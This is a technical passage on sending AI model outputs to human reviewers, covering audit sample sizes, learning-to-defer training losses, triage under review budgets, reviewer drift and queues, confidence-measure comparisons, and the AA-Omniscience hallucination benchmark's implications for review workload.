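If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without an error. One error in the 300 cases raises the bound to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

An audit plan that requires zero errors will often reject a good system. If the true error rate is 0.3%, a sample of 300 cases has a 59% chance of containing at least one error. It is better to decide in advance how high the bound on the error rate may be, and to take a sample large enough that a few errors will not push the bound above that limit.

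The bound hardly depends on how many cases the model accepted. A clean audit of 300 gives the same 1% whether the model accepted 10,000 cases or 100,000, but 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 errors. The bound also assumes that the auditors notice every error in the cases they check. If they miss half, the same clean audit shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. A random sample also contains few cases from a rare group. If a tenth of accepted cases belong to the group, an audit of 300 includes about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 bounds the group's error rate at only 9.5%. An organisation worried about a particular group has to sample it separately.

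Audits take time from targeted review. A desk that can read 3,000 cases a month uses a tenth of its capacity to audit 300, and the model will have been right on most of them. But the audits provide labels for cases in the range of scores that reviewers otherwise never see. The desk can combine these labels with the decisions on deferred cases, weighting each audited case by the number of cases it represents, to make a labelled set from current work. It can then use this set to reset the threshold when the audits show that errors have risen.

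## Learning to defer when the reviewer also errs

A single confidence threshold suits a reviewer who is equally good at every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and a case that defeats the model may defeat them too. Here are four invented cases and a reviewer with time for two of them:

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Gain from deferring |
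|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.97 | +0.17 |

The model alone would get 2.75 of the four cases right on average. Deferring the two cases where it is least confident, B and C, raises this to 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.35 + 0.80 = 2.95. Deferring the two that gain most from review, B and D, raises it to 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.40 + 0.97 = 3.17. If there is time for only one review, deferring the least confident case, C, gives 2.70, which is worse than no review. Reviewing all four gives 3.07, which is less than reviewing only B and D.

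In this example, the model's confidence is exactly right in every case, so better self-assessment would not help. Deciding which cases to send for review also requires the reviewer's chance of being right on each one. If that chance were the same for every case, review would help most where the model's confidence was lowest, and sorting by confidence would be the best policy. Sorting by confidence goes wrong to the extent that the reviewer's skill varies from case to case.

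The rule that Nalisnick and colleagues give, to defer when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right, needs one addition when reviews cost money. If a review costs c and a wrong answer costs L, defer when

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{human right} \mid x) - \max_{y} \mathbb{P}(y \mid x) > \frac{c}{L}$$

At £4 per review and £50 per error, the gain has to exceed 0.08, so B and D both qualify for review. At £20 per error, it has to exceed 0.20, and only B qualifies. If the reviewer is always right, this rule reduces to Chow's rule.

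### Learning the rule from past decisions

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer". Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on non-pigmented cases. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

Earlier training methods gave the model a fixed penalty for every case it deferred to the reviewer. Madras and colleagues instead give it a penalty based on the reviewer's loss on that case. They prove that the fixed penalty is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is constant.

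The experiments had no real reviewers, so a second classifier was trained to simulate one. On COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, this simulated reviewer also knew whether each person had reoffended violently, which is part of the outcome being predicted. Its predictions were then flipped 30% of the time for defendants younger than average, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer still outperformed both, because it sent more older defendants to the reviewer and fewer younger ones. This shows that the method can find a planted weakness, but not whether real reviewers have weaknesses this easy to find.

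Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied a training loss with a guarantee. The quantity to minimise is the error rate of the whole team:

$$\text{team error} = \mathbb{P}(\text{model keeps the case and } h(x)\neq y) + \mathbb{P}(\text{model defers the case and } m\neq y)$$

Here h is the classifier, y is the right answer and m is the reviewer's answer. A second function, the rejector, decides which cases the model defers to the reviewer.

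Gradient descent, the usual training method, can't work on this loss. It counts errors, so it stays flat while the model's scores change a little and then jumps when an answer flips. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate. The network produces one score g_k for each possible answer and one extra score g_⊥ for deferring, and softmax turns all of them into shares that add up to 1:

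$$L_{CE} = -\log\frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{g_k(x)}} \;-\; \mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{g_k(x)}}$$

Both sums run over every answer and ⊥. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which pushes up the share of the right answer. The second term pushes up the share of deferring, but only on training cases that the reviewer got right. On the others it is zero, so the model learns only to answer. After training, the system defers if g_⊥ is at least as large as the highest answer score.

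A surrogate is consistent if the functions that minimise it, out of all possible functions, also make the best decision on every case. For this one the proof is short. Write η_k for the probability that answer k is right and q for the probability that the reviewer is right. Averaged over many cases like x, the loss is −Σ η_k log s_k − q log s_⊥, where s stands for the shares. A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1 + q, so

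$$s_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q}, \qquad s_\perp = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

The shares all have the same denominator, so the deferral share is the largest exactly when q is at least as large as the highest η_k, which is the deferral rule without costs. In case B the shares are 0.85/1.85 = 0.46 for deferring and 0.60/1.85 = 0.32 for the model's answer, so the system defers. In case C they are 0.26 and 0.30, so it does not defer.

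The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag also tested their method on 200 synthetic problems where the classifier had to be a straight-line boundary. It beat a comparison of two separately trained confidence scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when they dropped the first term of the loss for cases the reviewer got right. With the full loss, it matched the comparison method. Dropping the term helped because the simple model could then neglect the cases that the reviewer handled well. However, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that any reweighting of that term breaks consistency.

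In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) construct a problem that a linear classifier and a linear rejector can solve together without error, and show that every earlier method they tried fails to find the pair. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair even slightly better than guessing. Their new surrogate loss is minimized by an error-free pair whenever one exists, but they could not establish whether it is consistent in the first sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) searches for a loss with both properties.

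### Keeping the reviewer's probability meaningful

An organisation with review costs or limited review hours needs q itself, not just a yes-or-no deferral decision, so that it can tell a gain of 0.25 from a gain of 0.17. The softmax surrogate provides q indirectly, since rearranging the formula for s_⊥ gives q = s_⊥/(1 − s_⊥). In case B, this gives 0.459/0.541 = 0.85, the correct value.

However, training does not constrain s_⊥ to stay below one half, and above one half the formula gives a "probability" greater than 1. Verma and Nalisnick trained a model with the surrogate loss on CIFAR-10, using a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even with those values capped at 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.58%, and the estimates overstated the reviewer's accuracy.

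They replace the single set of shares with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each answer ("is it this one?") and one for the reviewer ("will they be right?"). With φ(z) = log(1 + e^{−z}), which is small when z is large, the one-versus-all loss is

$$\psi = \phi(g_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k) + \begin{cases}\phi(g_\perp) & \text{if } m=y\\ \phi(-g_\perp) & \text{if } m\neq y\end{cases}$$

The first term raises the score of the right answer and the second lowers the scores of the wrong ones. The third trains the deferral score directly on whether the reviewer was right. The reviewer's probability is then 1/(1 + e^{−g_⊥}), which always lies between 0 and 1. This loss is also consistent, and its ECE in the same experiment was 3.01%. The probabilities of the answers no longer add up to 1, so only the top answer's probability is usable, but the deferral rule doesn't need the others. Verma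 and Nalisnick warn that the method may work poorly when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

These losses train the classifier and the deferral rule together. An organisation that buys access to a language model can't retrain it and has to learn the deferral rule separately. The natural procedure, which Mozannar and colleagues trace to Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, has three steps:

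1. Estimate the model's chance of being right on each case, for example from a recalibrated confidence score.
2. Train a second predictor on past reviews to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right on the same case.
3. Defer when the second number exceeds the first by more than the cost ratio c/L.

The separate method is also consistent, but its model can't specialise in the cases the reviewer finds hard, and it requires two predictors where joint training needs one. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a simulated reviewer. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% team accuracy and the separate method 62.3%. With the full training set, the average gap was about one percentage point.

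Separately trained parts can also combine badly. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier that detects offensive tweets. It wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 23 percentage points higher when they were in African-American English. The simulated reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the system chose between the classifier and the reviewer by comparing confidence scores, the gap grew to 45 points, and joint training did not significantly reduce it. Testing the model and the reviewers separately would not have revealed this larger gap.

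A router, a small model that only chooses who decides, can also learn from a single loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes such a loss for any number of fixed decision-makers. Each decision-maker has a cost on each case, made up of its error and its fee, and the loss gives more weight to those with lower costs. If C₀ is the largest possible cost and the router's loss is within u of its minimum, the average cost of its decisions is within 2√(C₀u) of the best possible. This guarantee is weak at realistic values. With C₀ = 1, a loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only that the average cost is within 0.2 of the best possible.

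The simplest method sets two cut-offs on the score of a trained binary classifier and defers the cases that fall between them to the reviewer. Madras and colleagues used it when their simulated reviewer was consistently accurate. They dropped it when the reviewer was inconsistent, because a rule based only on the score can't account for the reviewer being less accurate on younger defendants.

A score-based rule can still do well in medicine. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, adds deferral to a finished diagnostic model. It uses past cases with a recorded model score, clinical opinion and true diagnosis to learn at which scores clinicians are more accurate than the model. On UK breast cancer screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the programme's usual procedure, in which two people read each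 scan and an arbitration step settles disagreements. It did so at the same rate of missed cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed cases for three of five commercial AI systems.

These gains come from records of past readings. In practice, clinicians would know that the model had passed a case to them and might read it differently. CoDoC also treats any two cases with the same score alike, even if the clinician would do well on one and badly on the other.

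### Triage under a budget

When review hours are fixed, the best policy is to rank cases by the gain from deferring and work down the list until the hours run out. Mozannar and colleagues build the limit into training by capping the share of cases that the rejector may defer.

Raghu and colleagues also let the amount of human effort per case vary. In their framework f(x, k) is the expected human error on case x after k units of effort, such as k doctors' readings, and g(x) is the algorithm's expected error. The triage score is

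$$\tau(x) = f(x,k) - g(x)$$

The algorithm handles the cases with the highest scores, which frees effort for the others. If the budget allows one reading per case and the algorithm handles half the cases, the rest get two readings each.

One study divided eye photographs between doctors and an algorithm to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time, the algorithm alone about 4%, and the best division of labour about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and a small group of images accounted for a disproportionate share of its errors. Part of the improvement came from having doctors read some images more than once, so a clinic that sent doctors the right images but gave each only one reading should expect a smaller improvement.

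Okati and colleagues' *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) retrains the model as well. The method alternates between choosing which training cases to defer, given the current model, and updating the model on the cases it keeps. Because nobody knows in advance whether the model or the reviewer will be right on a new case, a separate predictor then learns which cases to defer. The resulting model can be worse than the original on the deferred cases without hurting the team's performance, as long as reviewers are available to handle them. If reviewers leave or the review budget shrinks, the model has to decide cases that its training neglected.

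### The labels a deferral rule needs

All these methods need two labels for each training case, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the correct answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the reviewer's answer from a radiologist outside that group, so each image needs at least four readings.

Estimating a reviewer's accuracy on one kind of case to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 labelled decisions when that accuracy is around 85%. Twenty kinds of case would take about 4,000, and a second reviewer with different strengths would need another 4,000.

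Mozannar and Sontag tried to get more out of a small set of human decisions. They had real annotators' labels for 5,000 images and only the correct answers for 50,000 more. They trained a predictor of annotator error on the first set and used it to fill in the missing human labels for the second. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a system using separately trained confidence scores, but it sent 48% of the images to people, compared with 21%. The simulated annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. The extra 1.2 points therefore required more than twice as much reviewing, and the two systems would have to be compared at the same coverage to show which defers better.

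### Reviewers who change

The standard set-up also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes q depend on time, since people tire and recover. The rule is otherwise the same, so the system defers at time t when the reviewer's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. One version of the method learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. Another feeds the reviewer's most recent known result into a recurrent network, a model that carries information forward from step to step.

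Their main test simulated reviewers whose accuracy over 50 steps followed the curves of three real image annotators. Team accuracies were 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% with a deferral rule that ignored time, and 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% with the recurrent version. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain was not distinguishable from zero. On chest X-rays, average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had amplified the simulated radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so this result does not predict the gain in practice.

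Nearly all of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the pattern, but the system learns whether the reviewer was right only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to someone who is having a bad morning, it can't detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

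When a reviewer is tired, the system hands more cases to the model. This is a problem for oversight because humans check less, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this is dangerous if the model is wrong. They want reviewers to be able to override it. An organisation could also use the same estimate to schedule a break or bring in someone else.

### Queues

When reviewers are busy, deferring a case also makes every later case wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the deferral threshold depend on the length of the queue. The system defers a case when the expected cost of the model being wrong exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the review fee plus the expected delay that one more case causes.

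This example keeps the earlier prices of £4 per review and £50 per error, and adds a waiting cost of 20p per case per round. The reviewer finishes a case in half of the rounds. If no more cases are coming, adding one to a queue of b cases costs £0.20 × (b + 1)/0.5 in waiting, which is 40p for an empty queue and £8.40 for a queue of 20. The marginal cost of deferral therefore rises from £4.40 to £12.40, and the confidence threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.75. An answer with a confidence of 0.85 should go to the reviewer if the queue is empty, but stand if 20 cases are waiting.

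The system also has to estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level as it runs, using only the cases that reviewers have finished, so an early overestimate can become permanent. If the first three reviewed answers at some level happen to be right, a simple average puts the accuracy at 100%, the system stops deferring those answers, and no later review can correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues use a lower confidence bound instead of the average, so the system keeps deferring answers at a level until it has enough evidence. In the worst case, the extra loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the loss per case shrinks towards zero. In their tests on maths and medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers kept up but was essential when they fell behind.

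Their reviewers are always right, so the problem in case C does not arise. When the queue is long and the reviewer can err, a method needs both corrections and should compare the gain from deferring with the marginal cost. Neither this method nor the one for changing reviewers makes both corrections.

### What the reviewer is told

A reviewer's chance of being right also depends on the information they receive with the case. Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose a decision-maker and, for a penalty, extra information to give them, such as a retrieved document. The best strategy is to first find the information option with the lowest expected loss for each decision-maker, including the penalty. No extra information is one of the options. The system then picks the decision-maker whose best option has the lowest loss.

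Choosing an expert and deciding whether to give them an extra source can go wrong when the two choices are trained by multiplying two losses. In the paper's example, the first expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without the source and 0.90 with it, while the second has 0.20 either way. The right decision is the first expert with no source. One common form of the combined training loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of their two expected losses. This gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it picks the second because of an option nobody would use. The paper's alternative estimates each option's error rate separately for cases that one fixed reference expert gets right and cases that expert gets wrong. In tests on fact-checking and on buying sensitive data, it had the lowest average loss at every price tried. But the experts in this framework respond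 to information in a fixed way, and people may not.

The information can also come from the model itself. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) built a system that reads medical reports and defers its uncertain cases to a clinician, along with its main reason for the diagnosis, its main reason against it and its estimated probability. For one spinal scan, the system gave a probability of 60%. Its reason for the diagnosis was a narrowing that pressed on a nerve, and its reason against was that the report never named the condition.

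Such notes could help the clinician or pull them towards the model's mistake. Either way, they change the clinician's accuracy, which the deferral rule depends on. An organisation that estimated its reviewers' accuracy from decisions made without the notes has to collect new decisions made with them before it can trust the comparison between reviewer and model.

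## Measuring whether confidence sends reviewers to the right cases

An organisation choosing between two models, or between two confidence scores for the same model, needs to know which would send more errors to its reviewers. There are several measures for comparing scores, and they can give different rankings on the same data. The table below shows invented results for two models that each answer seven of ten questions correctly. Each model's answers are sorted from most to least confident, so a row may show a different question for each model.

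| Position | Model A's confidence | Model A's answer | Model B's confidence | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right | 0.98 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.96 | Right | 0.96 | Right |
| 3 | 0.94 | Right | 0.94 | Right |
| 4 | 0.92 | Right | 0.92 | Right |
| 5 | 0.90 | Right | 0.90 | Right |
| 6 | 0.46 | Wrong | 0.88 | Right |
| 7 | 0.44 | Wrong | 0.86 | Right |
| 8 | 0.42 | Wrong | 0.84 | Right |
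| 9 | 0.36 | Right | 0.28 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.32 | Right | 0.22 | Wrong |

The next table shows the scores for both models. The costs are based on £4 per review, £50 per error, and reviewers who correct 70% of the wrong answers they read and make 10% of the right ones wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE with two bins | 0.03 | 0.08 | A |
| ECE with five bins | 0.29 | 0.08 | B |
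| Brier score | 0.148 | 0.117 | B |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.67 | A |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 0.146 | 0.324 | A |
| Errors caught with two reviews | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |
| Errors caught with five reviews | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| Expected cost with two reviews | £168 | £88 | B |
| Expected cost with five reviews | £75 | £115 | A |

### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, depends on the number of bins. With two bins, model A's five answers below 0.5 fall into one group. Their average confidence is 0.40 and two of the five are right, so the gap is zero. With five bins, the same answers split into a group of three wrong answers and a group of two right ones, with gaps of 0.44 and 0.66. Model A's ECE goes from better than model B's to much worse on the same answers and scores. Larger test sets reduce these swings,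 but opposite errors within a bin can still cancel.

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) recommends smooth ECE, which averages over neighbouring scores instead of cutting them into bins. Smooth ECE still doesn't measure how well scores rank cases, so a constant score can get a perfect result. ECE is also a poor check for an organisation that uses Chow's rule, because the rule needs accurate scores only near the threshold and ECE averages the gaps over all scores.

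The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If answers with the same confidence p_k form a group of size n_k with accuracy a_k, and ā is the accuracy on all n answers, the score splits into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-o_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

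In the earlier ECE example, 95% of the 800 answers at 0.9 were right, and 70% of the 200 answers at 0.6 were right. Their Brier score is 0.004 − 0.010 + 0.090 = 0.084. Recalibration could remove the 0.004. The 0.010 is the resolution, which helps a reviewer because it measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the average.

The largest term in the Brier score depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is better than 0.084, even though identical confidence scores can't help reviewers choose which answers to read. The Brier score is therefore a fair way to compare two confidence scores on the same answers, but a poor way to compare models with different accuracy.

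### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Each of model A's three errors ranks below five of its seven right answers, so 15 of the 21 pairs of an error and a right answer are in the correct order. Model B has 14 pairs in the correct order, because its two lowest-scored errors rank below all seven right answers and its confident error ranks below none.

AUROC counts every comparison equally, but reviewers read only the bottom of the list. If they have time for two cases, model A gives them two right answers and model B gives them two errors. Two cases drawn at random would contain 0.6 errors on average, so model A is worse than random at this budget despite its AUROC of 0.71. AUROC is a reasonable summary when the review budget is undecided, but once the budget is fixed, the order of cases above the cut-off doesn't matter.

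The area under the risk–coverage curve averages the selective risk over every level of coverage, so a lower area is better. However, it gives too much weight to confident errors. Model B's most confident answer is wrong, and because that error counts towards the selective risk at all ten levels of coverage, it accounts for 90% of model B's area. If we count wrong answers as a share of all ten cases instead of the accepted ones, the areas become 0.12 for model A and 0.13 for model B, and most of the difference disappears.

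The area also depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking. Random scores give an area about equal to the error rate, so a model that is wrong 5% of the time gets about 0.05 with useless scores, which is better than model A's 0.146. A common correction subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give, which is 0.065 for model A. This removes much of the effect of accuracy, but the result still averages over coverage levels that the organisation will never use.

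### Errors caught and total cost

The most direct measure of whether confidence sends reviewers to the right cases is the share of errors they catch when they can read a given number of cases. Neither model is better for every number. Reviewers with time for two cases catch more errors with Model B, because its two least confident answers are both wrong. Reviewers who can read five catch more with Model A, whose errors come just after two correct answers when its answers are ranked from least to most confident.

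Measuring the share of all errors that reach reviewers requires labels for the accepted cases too. *Knowing What You Know* sent reviewers 20% of business transactions, and 92.5% of those needed correcting. The reviewed transactions would include 82% of all errors if 5% of the accepted transactions were also wrong, but only 48% if 25% were.

Because reviewers also make mistakes, the last measure adds the cost of the errors that remain after review to the cost of reviewing. Model A with two reviews costs £168, more than the £150 its three errors would cost without review. With five reviews it costs £75, the lowest figure in the table. An organisation that compared the models only at a budget of two reviews would have chosen model B and missed this cheaper option.

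Measuring total cost takes the most data, since it requires observing real reviewers on the queue that the score produces. A practical order is to use AUROC to discard weak scores, compare the rest by errors caught at two or three realistic review budgets, and then run a trial with reviewers on the one or two that remain.

### Whether the measures track usefulness to people

Researchers seldom run such a trial. Devic and colleagues examined 40 methods for estimating the uncertainty of language models, all from papers whose stated aim was to help people make decisions. They argue that standard evaluation does not establish that the methods help.

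Part of the problem is the choice of test questions. Twenty-two benchmarks (standard test sets) appeared in at least two of the 40 papers. Seventeen of them tested question answering or common-sense reasoning, and 15 were multiple choice or had a fixed set of labels. Only 6.3% of requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, were factual questions. Devic and colleagues also checked whether each benchmark was connected to a task people would bring to a language model, had realistic inputs and was hard for people. Only Natural Questions and NQ-Open, which both come from real Google searches, met all three criteria. None of the 22 benchmarks involved decisions that could do harm if they were wrong.

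The benchmarks also leave out some kinds of uncertainty that reviewers face. Only one of the 22, AmbigQA, deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty. Of the 19 methods that learn from labelled data, only 10 had been tested on data that differed from their training data. Such tests matter for staffing because unfamiliar questions can double the review queue, as they did for Alves and Vermeersch's probe.

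Devic and colleagues also object that researchers typically report ECE or the Brier score for their methods, but few have tested whether a better score leads people to better decisions. They cite work on older kinds of model in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. They want studies that compare people who receive AI advice with its uncertainty, people who receive the advice alone and people who receive no advice. They also want researchers to test whether ECE and the Brier score predict the results of those studies. Similar checks on automatic scores for text have had mixed results. ROUGE, a score for summaries, correlated with human judgements, but BLEU, a score for translations, at times correlated poorly with them.

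Devic and colleagues argue against waiting to perfect the field's simple tests before paying for studies with people. Research on explaining AI decisions began that way, they note, and explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. Their evidence shows that a link between the measures and usefulness is mostly unproven for language models, but it doesn't rule one out.

The argument applies only partly to targeted oversight. Much of the evidence on calibrated advice concerns people who see a probability next to a recommendation, but a score used only to select cases for review can work without reviewers seeing it. Devic and colleagues accept that optimising ECE and the Brier score may already be useful for selective prediction. The right test for a review desk is also simpler than theirs. One group of reviewers gets the cases where the model is least confident, another gets the same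 number of randomly chosen cases, and the organisation compares the final error rates.

### AA-Omniscience

All the measures so far require a confidence score for each answer. A model's decision to abstain is a cruder signal, but anyone can observe it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests it on hard factual questions. When the company introduced the test, it argued that benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers reward models, and the laboratories that train them, for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

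*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Declan Jackson and three colleagues, describes how an AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people review them. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000. Models answer without tools, and each response counts as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports two main figures besides accuracy:

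$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The net score, which the first version called the AA-Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when a model is wrong as often as it is right. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. A rate of 70% means that when a model fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 70% of the time and a partial answer or none the other 30%, not that 70% of all its answers are wrong.

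A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate alone is not enough to recommend a model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest rate on the first version of the benchmark, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that is not among the leaders on accuracy or net score.

Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, even though that version had dropped the questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the published and unpublished questions were almost identical, so models do not seem to benefit from seeing the published ones in training.

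### From scores to workload

An overseer who reviews every abstention needs the number of questions in each category. Writing c for accuracy, N for the net score as a fraction and h for the hallucination rate, the two definitions give

$$c = \frac{N + h}{1 + h}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy, c, is 0.65/1.11, or 59%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is not in the top three, so it is at most 46, and its accuracy is at most about 48%. The table uses that maximum, so Argon's real queue may be longer.

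All figures are per 1,000 questions, with the same prices as before and six minutes per review. The reviewer has to answer each question the model abstains on from scratch. The last two columns differ in how often the reviewer succeeds.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Review hours | Cost if reviewers are always right | Cost if reviewers are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
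| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 10 | £11,400 | £12,900 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 | 50 | £3,000 | £10,500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 | 37 | £3,730 | £9,280 |

Fable's profile gives the overseer a short queue but releases 220 wrong answers without review. Argon's releases only 20 but requires five times as much review, more than a team with 40 hours could do. If reviewers are always right, Argon is the cheapest of the three. If they are right 70% of the time, they make 150 errors on Argon's queue, and Carbon becomes the cheapest.

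Fable and Argon have about the same net score but cost very different amounts here. The net score gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Chow's rule sets the same threshold when a review costs half as much as an error. Argon needs 400 more reviews than Fable and releases 200 fewer errors, so with perfect reviewers the two cost the same only if an error costs as much as two reviews. Here a review costs £4 and an error costs £50, or 12.5 times as much, so Argon is much cheaper.

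Artificial Analysis does not use the net score in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so Argon earns about 9.6 of the 15 available points and Fable about 8.4. An organisation that knows what errors and reviews cost it should use those costs in the calculation instead of these weights.

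A new release can also change reviewers' workload without changing the net score. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the same net score as Claude Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, the queue of partial and missing answers shrank from 126 to 90 while wrong answers rose from 220 to 238, so a manager who watched only the queue would think the new model had made oversight easier.

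The queue also includes cases that are not clear abstentions. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in that test, so it left 66 per 1,000 unanswered. The other 24 in the queue were apparently partial answers, and a system that sends only explicit refusals to people would release those as well.

These workloads come from deliberately hard questions, so ordinary work would produce fewer errors and fewer abstentions. The test also measures each model at only one level of caution. Argon may be able to answer fewer questions correctly than Fable, or it may be able to answer as many but withhold many of those answers, and its score would be the same either way. Artificial Analysis could find out by making the models answer every question and state a confidence, which would produce a full risk–coverage curve for each. If Fable had a confidence score that perfectly separated its wrong answers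 from its right ones, reviewers could read the 220 wrong answers and the 100 partial or missing ones for £1,280, compared with £2,000 for Argon's queue.

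## How preference training distorts confidence

The confidence scores that send cases to reviewers come from models trained in several stages, and the later stages change the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Before the later stages, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so the model had not become less capable.

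The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A a probability p, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest at p = 0.7, so the loss pushes the model towards calibration. Researchers call a loss with this property proper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. If multiplying the probabilities of all outputs with probability above some cut-off by a constant would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained model should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind.

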